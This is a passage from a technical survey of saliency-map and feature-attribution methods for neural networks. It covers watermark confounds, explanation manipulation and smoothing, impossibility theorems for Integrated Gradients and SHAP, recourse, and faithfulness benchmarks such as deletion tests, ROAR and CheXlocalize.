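Clark and colleagues then computed maps for each test image with and without the watermark, using five methods: deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (a relative of Integrated Gradients that uses random baselines) and two versions of LRP. They divided the average importance in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. For all three kinds of network, the ratio was around 1 without a watermark and around 2 with one.

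The next table shows the percentage of the variation in this ratio that each factor explains (R²). It also includes an edge detector's output and the image's own brightness values, neither of which depends on a network.

| Map | Watermark present or absent | Confounded or balanced training | Confounded or no-watermark training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45 | 2 | 26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 64 | 2 | 7 |
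| Gradient SHAP | 63 | 2 | 6 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 67 | 3 | 3 |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 54 | 3 | 10 |
| Edge detector | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Image values | 51 | 0 | 0 |

The presence of the watermark explained at least 45% of the variation for every method, while its link to the class explained at most 3%. The watermark's relative importance was highest in networks trained on images without watermarks. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect salience, or how strongly something stands out in the image.

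They tested this further by reversing the colour code, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The photographs looked the same, and the networks trained on them were about as accurate. But with Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule, the bright watermark now received less importance than the same area without it, and Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal for two of the three kinds of network. Multiplying the gradient by the input can explain this. If a watermark pixel has a value of 0.9 and a gradient of 1, its attribution is 0.9. After the reversal, the value is 0.1 and the gradient of an equivalent network is −1, so the attribution is −0.1. Deconvolution and the αβ-rule still marked the watermark, which suggests that they respond more to its edges than to its brightness.

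A second experiment changed the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Every method except deconvolution assigned more importance to lightness in brighter images, whether or not lightness had indicated the class in training.

### Did the networks respond to the watermark?

The choice of methods limits how far this result extends. Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule all multiply by the input or its difference from a baseline, deconvolution partly rebuilds the image, and the αβ-rule tends to lose information about the class. Earlier randomization studies gave reasons to expect problems with all five. Clark and colleagues did not test the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM, and they used only one type of convolutional network, with default settings.

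They also took absolute values, although Adebayo and colleagues had found that randomization changed the signs of attributions much more than their sizes. Suppose a watermark covers four pixels with attributions of 2, 2, 2 and 2 in a confounded network and 2, −2, 2 and −2 in a balanced one. The absolute values average 2 in both networks, but the signed values sum to 8 in the first and 0 in the second. A signed comparison might therefore have separated the networks better.

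A network may respond to a watermark that carries no information about the class. Networks trained without watermarks scored 89.8 on clean images, 87.1 when half the images had a watermark, and 84.7 when most dogs but few cats had one. The watermark evidently affected their output, and the larger drop suggests that it made them less likely to classify an image as a dog. A map that highlights the watermark may therefore be faithful to such a network, even though the network never learned anything about watermarks.

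A balanced network could also use the watermark as a suppressor, much as a medical model uses age to correct blood pressure. It could estimate the watermark's brightness against plain background and subtract that brightness where the watermark covers the animal's fur. The watermark would then contribute to the calculation without being a shortcut. Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" such a network could lower its accuracy for no benefit. Suppression can't be the main explanation for their results, since the maps gave the watermark more importance in networks that had no chance to learn it.

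The study is therefore stronger evidence about informativeness than about faithfulness. Its comparison of confounded and balanced networks is still hard to dismiss. When the watermark was no longer linked to the class, the confounded networks lost 13 points and the balanced networks lost almost nothing, yet the two groups' maps were nearly indistinguishable by this measure. An engineer who saw a bright watermark on one of these maps could not tell whether the network was using it as a shortcut.

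### The horse photographs again

Clark and colleagues chose watermarks because LRP's best-known success was finding a source tag on horse photographs, in a 2019 study by Lapuschkin and colleagues. Using the same LRP settings, Clark and colleagues got heatmaps that highlighted the watermark even for networks in which it could not have indicated a class. The horse heatmap alone is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relied on the tag. Cutting the tag out and pasting it onto another photograph provided the convincing evidence.

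Salience doesn't fully explain the heatmaps in the 2019 study, however. The deep neural network's heatmap centred on the horse and rider even though the tag stood out just as much in the image, so the difference between the classifiers' heatmaps must have come from the classifiers themselves or from how LRP works on each of them.

The same study also found a shortcut that was hard to notice. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped large numbers of heatmaps by similarity, a procedure they call spectral relevance analysis. For the horse classifier, this separated photographs in which the heatmap marked a horse and rider, a source tag, or hurdles and other riding equipment. For the neural network, one unusual group contained aeroplane photographs in which the heatmaps marked the padding, the border added to make each photograph square. This padding was mostly plain blue sky, so an edge detector would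 have marked little there, and the researchers had missed it when they inspected heatmaps one by one. Changing how they padded the photographs strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that it had learned to use the border.

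## Does a map determine how the model would behave on a changed input?

A saliency map does not determine how a model would behave on a changed input, although people often use one to predict this. If the map marks a watermark, they expect removing the watermark to change the output, and if the map leaves a region blank, they expect changes there to make no difference. This expectation proved correct for the source tag on the horse photographs. But two models with the same map can react in opposite ways, and maps can also differ between models that always react alike.

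### One behaviour, several maps

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed a network's saliency maps without changing its outputs. They added a constant to every input and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel it out.

Suppose a model computes f(x) = 2x. At x = 1, the output and gradient are both 2, and gradient times input is 2 × 1 = 2. Recording every input one unit higher and lowering the model's bias by 2 to compensate gives a new model, 2x − 2. The old input of 1 is now recorded as 2, so the output is still 2 × 2 − 2 = 2. The gradient is also still 2, but gradient times input is now 2 × 2 = 4.

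Kindermans and colleagues argue that recoding the input should change a map only if it changes the model's output, which they call input invariance. They tested this on two equivalent versions of a network that classified handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. One version took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other took the same images with values from −1 to 0. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation produced identical maps for both versions. Gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros produced different maps.

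Integrated Gradients passed the test with a black baseline because the value for black shifted from 0 to −1 along with all the other pixel values. In the toy model, shifting the baseline from 0 to 1 likewise restores the original attribution, (2 − 1) × 2 = 2. Kindermans and colleagues then made the black baseline fail too by adding the same checkerboard pattern to every image. The software still used a uniform image as the baseline, but a uniform image no longer represented black, so the checkerboard appeared in the map.

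These failures all come from the baseline. The digits are white on black, so in the second coding the value 0 means white, and gradient times input compares the image with a white page instead of a black one. Each map is correct for its own baseline, but a reader who doesn't know how the software codes brightness can't tell which baseline that is. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data, which removes the effect of a constant shift but isn't guaranteed to work for other transformations. SmoothGrad doesn't help, since it passes or fails with the method it averages.

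### Small changes to a photograph

A map can also change when the network and its coding stay the same. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered 512 ImageNet photographs so slightly that people could not see the difference and the network kept its correct label, yet the maps changed greatly. In one case the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the maps now marked a cloud above it. This happened with the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, although Integrated Gradients maps were the hardest to change.

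Random changes to an image can also alter its map. Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8, on what is normally a scale of 256 levels. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The noise mostly reordered individual pixels and changed the overall shape of the maps little, whereas a deliberate alteration can move the highlight to a different object.

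Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered images to produce maps they had chosen in advance. They changed a photograph of a dog until its map resembled that of a cat photograph, and gave another image a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". They tested six methods of computing maps on VGG-16, with 100 images for each. The predicted class never changed, and the network's outputs typically moved by only about 0.001. Three other image networks gave similar results.

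Guided backpropagation was one of the six methods, and its maps could still be manipulated even though they hardly change with the class. The attack required only a changed photograph, whereas Pruthi and colleagues had to retrain a model to hide its attention to certain words.

### Why a small step can move the whole map

A small change to the input can move a gradient map entirely from one input variable to another, even when the output stays the same. For example, let f(x₁, x₂) be the larger of its two inputs, which gives the function a corner where x₁ = x₂. The output is 1.01 at both (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), but the gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) also jumps, from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01), because the variable that is larger at each point is also larger all along the line from the baseline.

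Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect by curvature. The inputs that share an output form a surface, much as places at the same height form a contour line on a hiking map, and the gradient always points at right angles to it. Where the contour bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way. For networks without sharp corners, they prove the limit

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, p₀)

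where p and p₀ are two inputs with the same output, n is the gradient scaled to length 1, d is the distance between the inputs along the surface, and λ is the strongest curvature nearby. At the corners between a ReLU network's linear pieces, the curvature has no upper limit.

The number of pixels also matters. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that many changes, each too small to see, can add up to a large change in the gradient. This fits their tests, in which small CIFAR-10 images were harder to manipulate than ImageNet photographs.

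Rounding off the corners makes maps more stable. Dombrowski and colleagues compute the map from a copy of the network in which a smooth curve called softplus replaces each ReLU:

softplus(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βx))

A smaller β gives a rounder corner, and they found that a β of about 1 worked well. The larger of two inputs equals x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), so the same replacement works for it. With β = 1, the gradient is about (0.502, 0.498) at (1.01, 1) and (0.498, 0.502) at (1, 1.01), so it no longer jumps between these points.

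In their experiments, softplus smoothing restored the original maps of the manipulated images for all the methods. SmoothGrad had a similar effect, but it takes 10 to 50 backward passes where softplus takes one. They prove that the two methods are nearly equivalent for a network with one layer. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can try to manipulate the smoothed map directly, but this is much less successful than manipulating the unsmoothed map.

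Smoothing changes the function that the map describes. At (1.01, 1) the smoothed function outputs about 1.70 instead of 1.01. Its map gives x₁ and x₂ almost equal weight, although x₂ has no effect on the real output until it rises by more than 0.01. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the unsmoothed maps are correct, since each gives the slope at its own input. Their experiments show that we cannot assume a map also holds for a neighbouring photograph, even one that looks identical.

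### One map, several behaviours

The slope at the input makes up only a small part of an Integrated Gradients attribution. For a function of one variable, completeness requires the attribution to equal the function's value at the input minus its value at the baseline, regardless of its values in between. The table compares three made-up functions, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Integrated Gradients | Output at 1.1 |
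|---|---|---|---|---|
| f: equals x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| g: rises to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| h: falls from 3 to 0.5 at x = 0.5, then equals x | 3 | 1 | −2 | 1.1 |

The functions f and g have the same attribution, but raising the input slightly increases f and lowers g. The functions f and h are identical from 0.5 upwards but have attributions of opposite sign. An attribution of zero does not mean that a small change in the input would leave the output unchanged. A function that rises from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and returns to 0 at x = 1 has an attribution of 0 at x = 1, where its slope is −2.

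*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of why such readings matter. Researchers studying cancer trials used Shapley values to examine the rules for admitting patients, and took values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's measured benefit.

Their theorem shows how general the problem is. Suppose a user wants to know how a model's output responds when one feature moves by up to δ from its present value, and has narrowed the answer down to two possible behaviours, such as a certain rise and a certain fall. The user looks at the map and answers "rising" or "falling", perhaps with the help of a coin. Let p be the lowest probability of a correct answer among all the models that rise in this way, and q the lowest among all those that fall. Then

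p + q ≤ 1

A user who ignores the map and always answers "rising" has p = 1 and q = 0. A user who tosses a coin has p = q = 0.5. In both cases p + q is already 1, so in the worst case no way of reading the map beats guessing.

The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would have if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.
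- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. A black image normally does.
- The possible models include functions that behave in either of the two ways near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions. Linear models cannot, and for them attributions do reveal how the output will change.

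Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and Grad-CAM fall outside the theorem because they are not complete and linear.

### How the proof works

The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues builds models like g and h. They start with any behaviour near the input and any target attribution for the feature. They keep that behaviour within δ of the input and attach a straight piece with a freely chosen slope outside that range. Changing the slope changes the output at the baseline and therefore, by completeness, the attribution. Some slope therefore produces the target attribution.

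The same construction can produce two models with identical attributions, one with a rising behaviour and one with a falling behaviour. Any test that uses only the map, even a randomised one, therefore has the same probability of answering "rising" for both. If that probability is 0.8, the test is right about the rising model 80% of the time and about the falling one 20% of the time. Its probabilities of being right about the two models, p and q, therefore can't add up to more than 1.

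A map has far fewer numbers than the model it summarises, so we should expect some pairs of models to share a map. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge this and add that, whatever difference the user wants to detect, there are always two models that differ in that way but share a map.

The plain gradient does better when the input changes only slightly. It gives the slope at the input, so for small enough changes it can separate models whose output barely reacts from models whose output reacts clearly, without any errors. In the table, the gradients at x = 1 are 1, −2 and 1, which predict the outputs at 1.1 exactly. Methods that are complete and linear do no better than guessing even for tiny changes, because they still depend on the model's behavior at a distant baseline.

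How small a change must be for the gradient to predict its effect depends on the model. If a model outputs the larger of its two inputs, its gradient for x₂ at (1.01, 1) is 0. This correctly predicts that raising x₂ has no effect, but only until x₂ has risen by 0.01. After that, the output rises with x₂. The abrupt changes in the gradient that make gradient maps easy to manipulate also limit the range over which they predict the output accurately.

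### Do trained networks behave like the worst case?

The theorem covers every model that a network could represent, but training produces only some of them. If training never produced functions like g, a user might do much better than the theorem guarantees. However, Bilodeau and colleagues note that for every model on which a test is right, there is an equally simple one on which it is wrong, so a preference for simple functions during training would not rule out the failures.

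Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, across a family of curves like ax² − x, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. For example, at x = 1, with baseline values that average 0 and whose squares average 0.6 (made-up figures), the slope is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.4a − 1. If a = 1, the slope is +1 but the attribution is −0.6. The signs disagree whenever a lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens in about 30% of draws from a standard normal distribution.

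To test real networks, the researchers trained ten on each of eight data sets, starting each network from different random values. Five of the data sets were tables, such as credit applications and measurements of wine, and three contained small images. For 20 test examples from each data set, they moved one feature at a time up and down by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then checked whether the attributions could be used to predict in which direction the output would rise, and whether it would react strongly at all.

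Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. For Integrated Gradients, a baseline with every feature at its lowest value generally did better than a baseline of zeros, but nothing in the data indicated this beforehand. On images, every method was near chance. On some tabular datasets, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect this is because the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough for their gradients to stay constant over the range tested.

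These results suggest that the theorem is relevant beyond artificial functions, but the image experiments were narrow. Each feature was a single pixel, and the researchers checked a sample of ten, whereas people usually read a map by regions. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments don't show whether a bright region predicts how the model responds when someone covers all of it.

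The test also covered small changes from the present input, which Integrated Gradients does not measure. For f and g in the table, the attribution of 1 correctly gives the drop in output if the input returns to the baseline. With several features, a feature's attribution may not equal the drop from returning that feature to its baseline. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns x₂ an attribution of 0, yet setting x₂ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

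### Advice on changing the outcome

Someone whose loan application a model has rejected may want to know what to change. Researchers call this kind of guidance recourse. An attribution provides recourse if moving the features in its direction, by an amount the person can manage, improves the outcome enough. It also seems fair to give nearly identical applicants nearly identical advice, so the attribution should not change abruptly when the input changes slightly.

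Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that recourse and robustness can conflict. For any reasonable way of measuring what the person wants, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method achieves both. This theorem applies to all attribution methods, not only the complete and linear ones covered by the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.

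The conflict appears even in f(x) = x². Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. Moving right works from any point above −0.75, since (−0.75 + 2)² − (−0.75)² = 1, and by symmetry moving left works from any point below 0.75. Only one direction works outside that range, so the attribution must be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If the attribution is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. A person at that point could reach the goal by moving either way, but an attribution of zero doesn't indicate a direction.

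SmoothGrad gives 2x for this function. This value changes continuously with x, but it is zero at x = 0, so it doesn't show the person there which way to change x. Fokkema and colleagues show the same failure with a hypothetical check of profile pictures, which accepts a picture if the average brightness of the person differs enough from that of the background. When the two averages are equal, the gradient is zero at every pixel and the map is blank, although darkening the background enough would get the picture accepted.

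Counterfactual explanations make the opposite trade-off. They find the nearest input with an acceptable outcome and present the difference as advice. Suppose a model rejects everyone inside a circle. A person slightly to the left of the centre is told to move left and a person slightly to the right is told to move right, so two almost identical people receive opposite advice. Fokkema and colleagues consider this the less serious fault when the explanation is meant to provide recourse.

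Their result concerns particular inputs of particular models. With a linear classifier the best direction never switches. More generally, the conflict disappears if the acceptable inputs form a region without dents or holes, because the nearest acceptable point is then unique. Neural networks rarely come with this guarantee. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that the conflict arises only near places where the right direction switches, while their own theorem applies at every input. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that listing all the directions that work could avoid the conflict. The person at x = 0 would then learn that moving either left or right would work, and the list could change gradually from one applicant to the next.

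### Maps of retrained networks

Developers regularly retrain their models, which may change the maps even if accuracy stays the same. *Signal or noise?* compared networks that classify electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The networks were trained on the same task and data with different random seeds, and all performed well. The correlation between their maps averaged only 0.52. It was 0.57 for recognising a normal heart rhythm, a simple task in which few parts of the recording should matter.

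The study compares this with implementation invariance, but that axiom applies only to networks that compute the same function. Two equally accurate networks can still react differently to changed inputs, and then their maps should differ. The finding is a better argument against treating one network's map as a discovery about the heart than against the attribution methods.

Such disagreements may be unavoidable when features are correlated. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, an unreviewed preprint, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that no ranking of correlated features can simultaneously reflect each model, stay stable under retraining and put every feature in order. However, their result applies to rankings of feature importance for a whole model, not to maps of single inputs.

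### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs to answer it. To find out whether a model reacts to a feature, a user can draw n random values within δ of the present one, run the model on each and see whether the output changes. If the output never depends on the feature in that range, the test never raises a false alarm. If it changes by at least ε somewhere in the range, the probability of detecting this is

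1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4, and five runs detect the dependence with a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%. Knowing L does not rescue Integrated Gradients or SHAP, because the counterexamples in the proof can satisfy the same limit.

The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary independently. For a watermark of ten pixels and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. A real watermark may cover thousands of pixels, and for a large network the user may not know L. They present the method as proof that a reliable test exists and leave finding an efficient one as an open problem.

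A narrower question can take far less computation to answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, cut the whole source tag out of a horse photograph. Running the classifier once more on the edited photograph shows what it does without the tag. Testing whether it would also react to a smaller or fainter tag takes further runs.

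## How is the faithfulness of a map measured?

Researchers have no correct map to test faithfulness against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew what mattered to a model would not need to estimate it. Randomization tests like those of Adebayo and colleagues can rule a method out, but they don't show which of the methods that pass is best. To rank methods, researchers use indirect tests, such as removing the marked pixels or comparing the map with an expert's outline.

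### Removing and restoring patches

A deletion test removes parts of an image in order of their map values, highest first, and records the model's score after each removal. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. The area under the resulting curve summarises the test, and a smaller area is better. The table shows a made-up image cut into four equal patches, which two maps rank differently.

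| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A's order | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Map B's order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.525 |

The area is the average height of the curve. For map A, the midpoints between neighbouring scores are 0.65, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.1, which average 0.30, so A ranks above B.

An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the patches, highest-scored first, so a larger area under the curve is better. If B's order is the exact reverse of A's, the insertion test needs no new runs, because restoring only A's top patch gives the same image as removing the other three, which B's order removes first. A's insertion curve is therefore B's deletion curve read backwards, with an area of 0.525, and B's insertion area is 0.30.

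Deletion and insertion tests can contradict each other when an image contains redundant evidence. Suppose either the head or the tail of a dog is enough for a score of 0.9, and the score falls to 0.1 only when both are missing. A map that ranks the head first and the tail last has an area under the score curve of 0.8 on both tests, which is the best possible result for insertion and the worst possible for deletion. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* that deletion tests assume a prediction has only one correct explanation.

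Both tests also use only the order of the patches, so they hardly penalise a map for marking too much. Singh and colleagues compare two masks for the same image and find nearly identical insertion and deletion scores, even though one mask includes large areas that the model clearly did not use. They instead propose a metric that subtracts a penalty for the share of the image that a map marks.

### The trouble with blanked images

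An image with blank patches is unlike anything the network saw in training, which may itself lower the score, whatever the patches contained. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore contained most of the information needed, but the original network could not use it.

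The replacement value also affects which map scores best, even for a linear model. For example, if the model's score is 2x₁ + x₂ and the input is (2, 3), replacing x₁ with 0 lowers the score by 4 and replacing x₂ with 0 lowers it by 3. The best map then ranks x₁ first, as gradient times input does. If the replacement value is 2, the score drops by 0 for x₁ and by 1 for x₂, so the best map ranks x₂ first, as Integrated Gradients does with a baseline of (2, 2). A deletion test therefore favours methods whose baseline matches the test's replacement value.

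Poolpol and colleagues measured how much this choice matters for their breast-scan classifier. They replaced patches with values darker or brighter than any in the test scans ("black" and "white"), or with the lowest intensity in each scan. They also tried attention masking, which stops the transformer from attending to the removed patches and leaves their intensities unchanged. The table shows the areas from the deletion tests, where lower is better.

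| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient-weighted rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beat a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. Guessing evenly among the three classes would give a confidence of 0.33, so the model's confidence probably fell sharply after the first few black patches, wherever they were. With attention masking, the same methods clearly beat the random order.

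Other details of the test affected the ranking. Over the first 30% of removals, gradient-weighted rollout did slightly better than Grad-CAM (0.110 against 0.117), but Grad-CAM had the better insertion score (0.637 against 0.621). The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so the results from the 116 test scans don't show which method is better.

Poolpol and colleagues recommend using attention masking for transformers and comparing maps that depend on the class separately from maps that don't. They also want these tests done before any clinical interpretation. But attention masking works only for models with attention, and a scan with missing patches may still be unusual for the network.

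### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to test whether accuracy drops because the removed pixels were informative or because the altered images look unfamiliar to the network. They compute a map for every training and test image, replace a fixed share of each image's pixels, starting with the highest-scoring, with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. The new network has learned from images with the same kind of holes, so if its accuracy drops, the removed pixels probably contained useful information. The method takes a lot of computation. The study needed more than 1,000 trained networks to cover 18 ways of computing maps, several levels of removal and three collections of photographs, with five training runs for each combination.

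The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad did worse than the individual maps it averages. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad computes the variance of the noisy maps. For example, if a pixel's gradient is 3 in half of the noisy copies and −3 in the other half, SmoothGrad gives it 0, while both variants give it 9.

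However, ROAR evaluates a map using a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose a model has to predict y from x₁ = y + ε, x₂ = ε and x₃ = ε, and computes x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃. Setting x₂ to zero adds an error of ε/2, so this model relies on x₂. A model retrained without x₂ can compute x₁ − x₃ instead and predict y perfectly, so x₂ would count as unimportant under ROAR.

Hooker and colleagues demonstrate ROAR on artificial data with a similar structure. Only four of the 16 inputs contain information about the label, but all 16 share a common disturbance. When the researchers removed the 12 uninformative inputs without retraining, a linear model soon lost accuracy. With retraining, accuracy held until they reached the informative inputs. They treat the loss of accuracy without retraining as an error that ROAR corrects. But a linear model can use the uninformative inputs as suppressors,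 like x₂ and x₃ above, so the loss may correctly show what the original model relied on. In such cases, ROAR measures how informative the inputs are more than how faithful the map is.

Redundant evidence is a problem for ROAR too, because accuracy may not fall until every copy of the evidence is removed. Hooker and colleagues therefore test several levels of removal. Singh and colleagues note that ROAR gives one result for a whole data set, so it can't evaluate the map of a single image.

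### A bias towards solid shapes

ROAR also gives some maps better scores because of their shape. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared removing scattered random pixels from bird photographs with removing a single random rectangle. Neither method used a map. The table shows accuracy after retraining, in per cent.

| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
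| Scattered pixels | 76 | 73 | 71 | 68 | 62 |
| One rectangle | 66 | 44 | 28 | 17 | 5 |

Neither choice depends on a network, yet the rectangle is a far better "explanation" by ROAR's standard. A network can probably infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but a rectangle may cover the whole bird.

Blurring a map has a similar effect. A blur filter uses only the finished map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet in 76 of 81 comparisons, blurring lowered the retrained accuracy and so improved the map's ROAR score. The figure was 78 of 81 for ROAD, a later variant with a different removal procedure. Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, gave mixed results. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported, on a smaller scale, that smoothing its own method's maps brought their ROAR results level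 with Grad-CAM's.

This bias does not explain why the plain gradient failed to beat random pixels, because the gradient's maps are scattered too. Beating random pixels is weaker evidence that a smooth map is faithful, because a random rectangle would also beat them.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can test a map against a partly known answer by building images in which only one part predicts the label. Yona and Greenfeld did this with images of digits and shapes, and Albuquerque and colleagues did it with altered pathology slides. If a network classifies such images accurately, it must be using that part, so a map that leaves it blank is wrong.

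A map that also marks something outside the planted part is harder to fault, because the network may use an uninformative part as a suppressor or merely react to it, as some of Clark and colleagues' networks did to watermarks. The planted part may also be larger than the part the network uses. A network that has to tell a 3 from an 8 may need only the left side of the digit, so a faithful map could leave the right side blank and score lower as a result. These images also usually contain fewer cues than photographs, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on real data.

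### Comparing maps with human annotations

Localization benchmarks compare a map with an outline people drew around the labelled object. The usual measure, intersection over union, divides the area the map and the outline share by the total area they cover together. For example, if a map marks 60 cells, the outline contains 40, and they share 20, the score is 20/80 = 0.25. A less strict measure, the hit rate, is the percentage of maps whose brightest point falls inside the outline.

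The 2022 benchmark CheXlocalize applies both measures to chest X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten findings, including enlarged hearts, lung lesions and implanted devices. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to set a human standard. The benchmark tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion. All seven fell significantly short of the human standard.

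Grad-CAM generally came closest to the radiologists, but on average it scored 24.0% below them on overlap and 29.4% below them on hit rate. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%, and Grad-CAM did worse on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. It overlapped more than the radiologists did with the reference outlines for two findings, collapsed lung tissue and lung tissue filled with fluid. The radiologists did not match the outlines perfectly either, and their best average overlap for any finding was 0.72.

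The network identified X-rays containing devices such as pacemakers and tubes almost perfectly, but Grad-CAM's overlap with the outlines of those devices was only 0.16. The network may have relied on something else that tends to appear in the same X-rays, or the map, a 14×14 grid stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide, may have been too coarse to trace a thin tube. A low overlap doesn't show whether the problem is in the model or the map. Overlap measures plausibility, which is how well the model and map together match what an expert expects.

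The breast-scan study also found that plausible-looking maps can differ in faithfulness. In a scan of a malignant lesion, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, but their deletion scores across the test set differed considerably.

Some researchers use recordings of where people look instead of outlines. *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, 2023) compared maps from seven methods with gaze recordings for 50 photographs. It also tested a fake map, a blurred spot in the centre of every image. The spot correlated with human gaze at 0.35, higher than five of the seven real methods, including Grad-CAM at 0.28. People tend to look at the middle of a photograph, so a map can match their gaze without using the network. The spot came last on another measure of similarity, however.

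### When methods and metrics disagree

Xu-Darme and colleagues also tested a fake map that marked the whole image except one corner. It got the best possible score on Average Drop but came last on the deletion test. Average Drop measures how much confidence the model loses when the photograph is multiplied by the map. The fake map left the photograph almost intact, so the model lost hardly any confidence.

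The ranking of the real methods also depended on the metric. SmoothGrad was best on deletion, the plain gradient was best on Average Drop, and ML-FEM, a method that ignores the class, matched human gaze best. The rank correlation between deletion and Average Drop was 0.71, while the correlation between Average Drop and agreement with gaze was −0.79. These figures are imprecise because they come from only seven methods and 50 photographs.

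Some of the disagreement arises because the metrics measure different things. One makes tiny changes to a photograph, about as large as turning one pixel from white to black, and checks whether the map predicts the change in the score. This treats the map as a gradient and so tests sensitivity. The deletion test changed the photographs roughly 150 times as much, which makes it closer to a test of contribution. Its rank correlation with the test of tiny changes was 0.43, and a method could reasonably do well on one and badly on the other.

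Even a single metric may not give a stable ranking. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found that papers calculated the same metric in different ways, which could significantly affect the results. They also applied reliability measures from psychological testing and found that some metrics were too inconsistent from one map to the next to give trustworthy rankings. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) proposes a similar reliability check for new metrics. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, concluded from experiments across methods and metrics that existing evaluations rely on hidden assumptions and do not compare maps fairly.

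Maps with equal scores can also mark different areas. Poolpol and colleagues show a scan without a lesion for which Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout marked noticeably different areas, although their deletion scores with attention masking were equal. Equal scores can arise, for example, when a model needs to see both the head and the tail of a dog, so that removing either one makes the model's score for the dog collapse. A map that ranks the head first and one that ranks the tail first then do equally well, and the test gives a user no reason to prefer either.

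### Optimising a map for its own test

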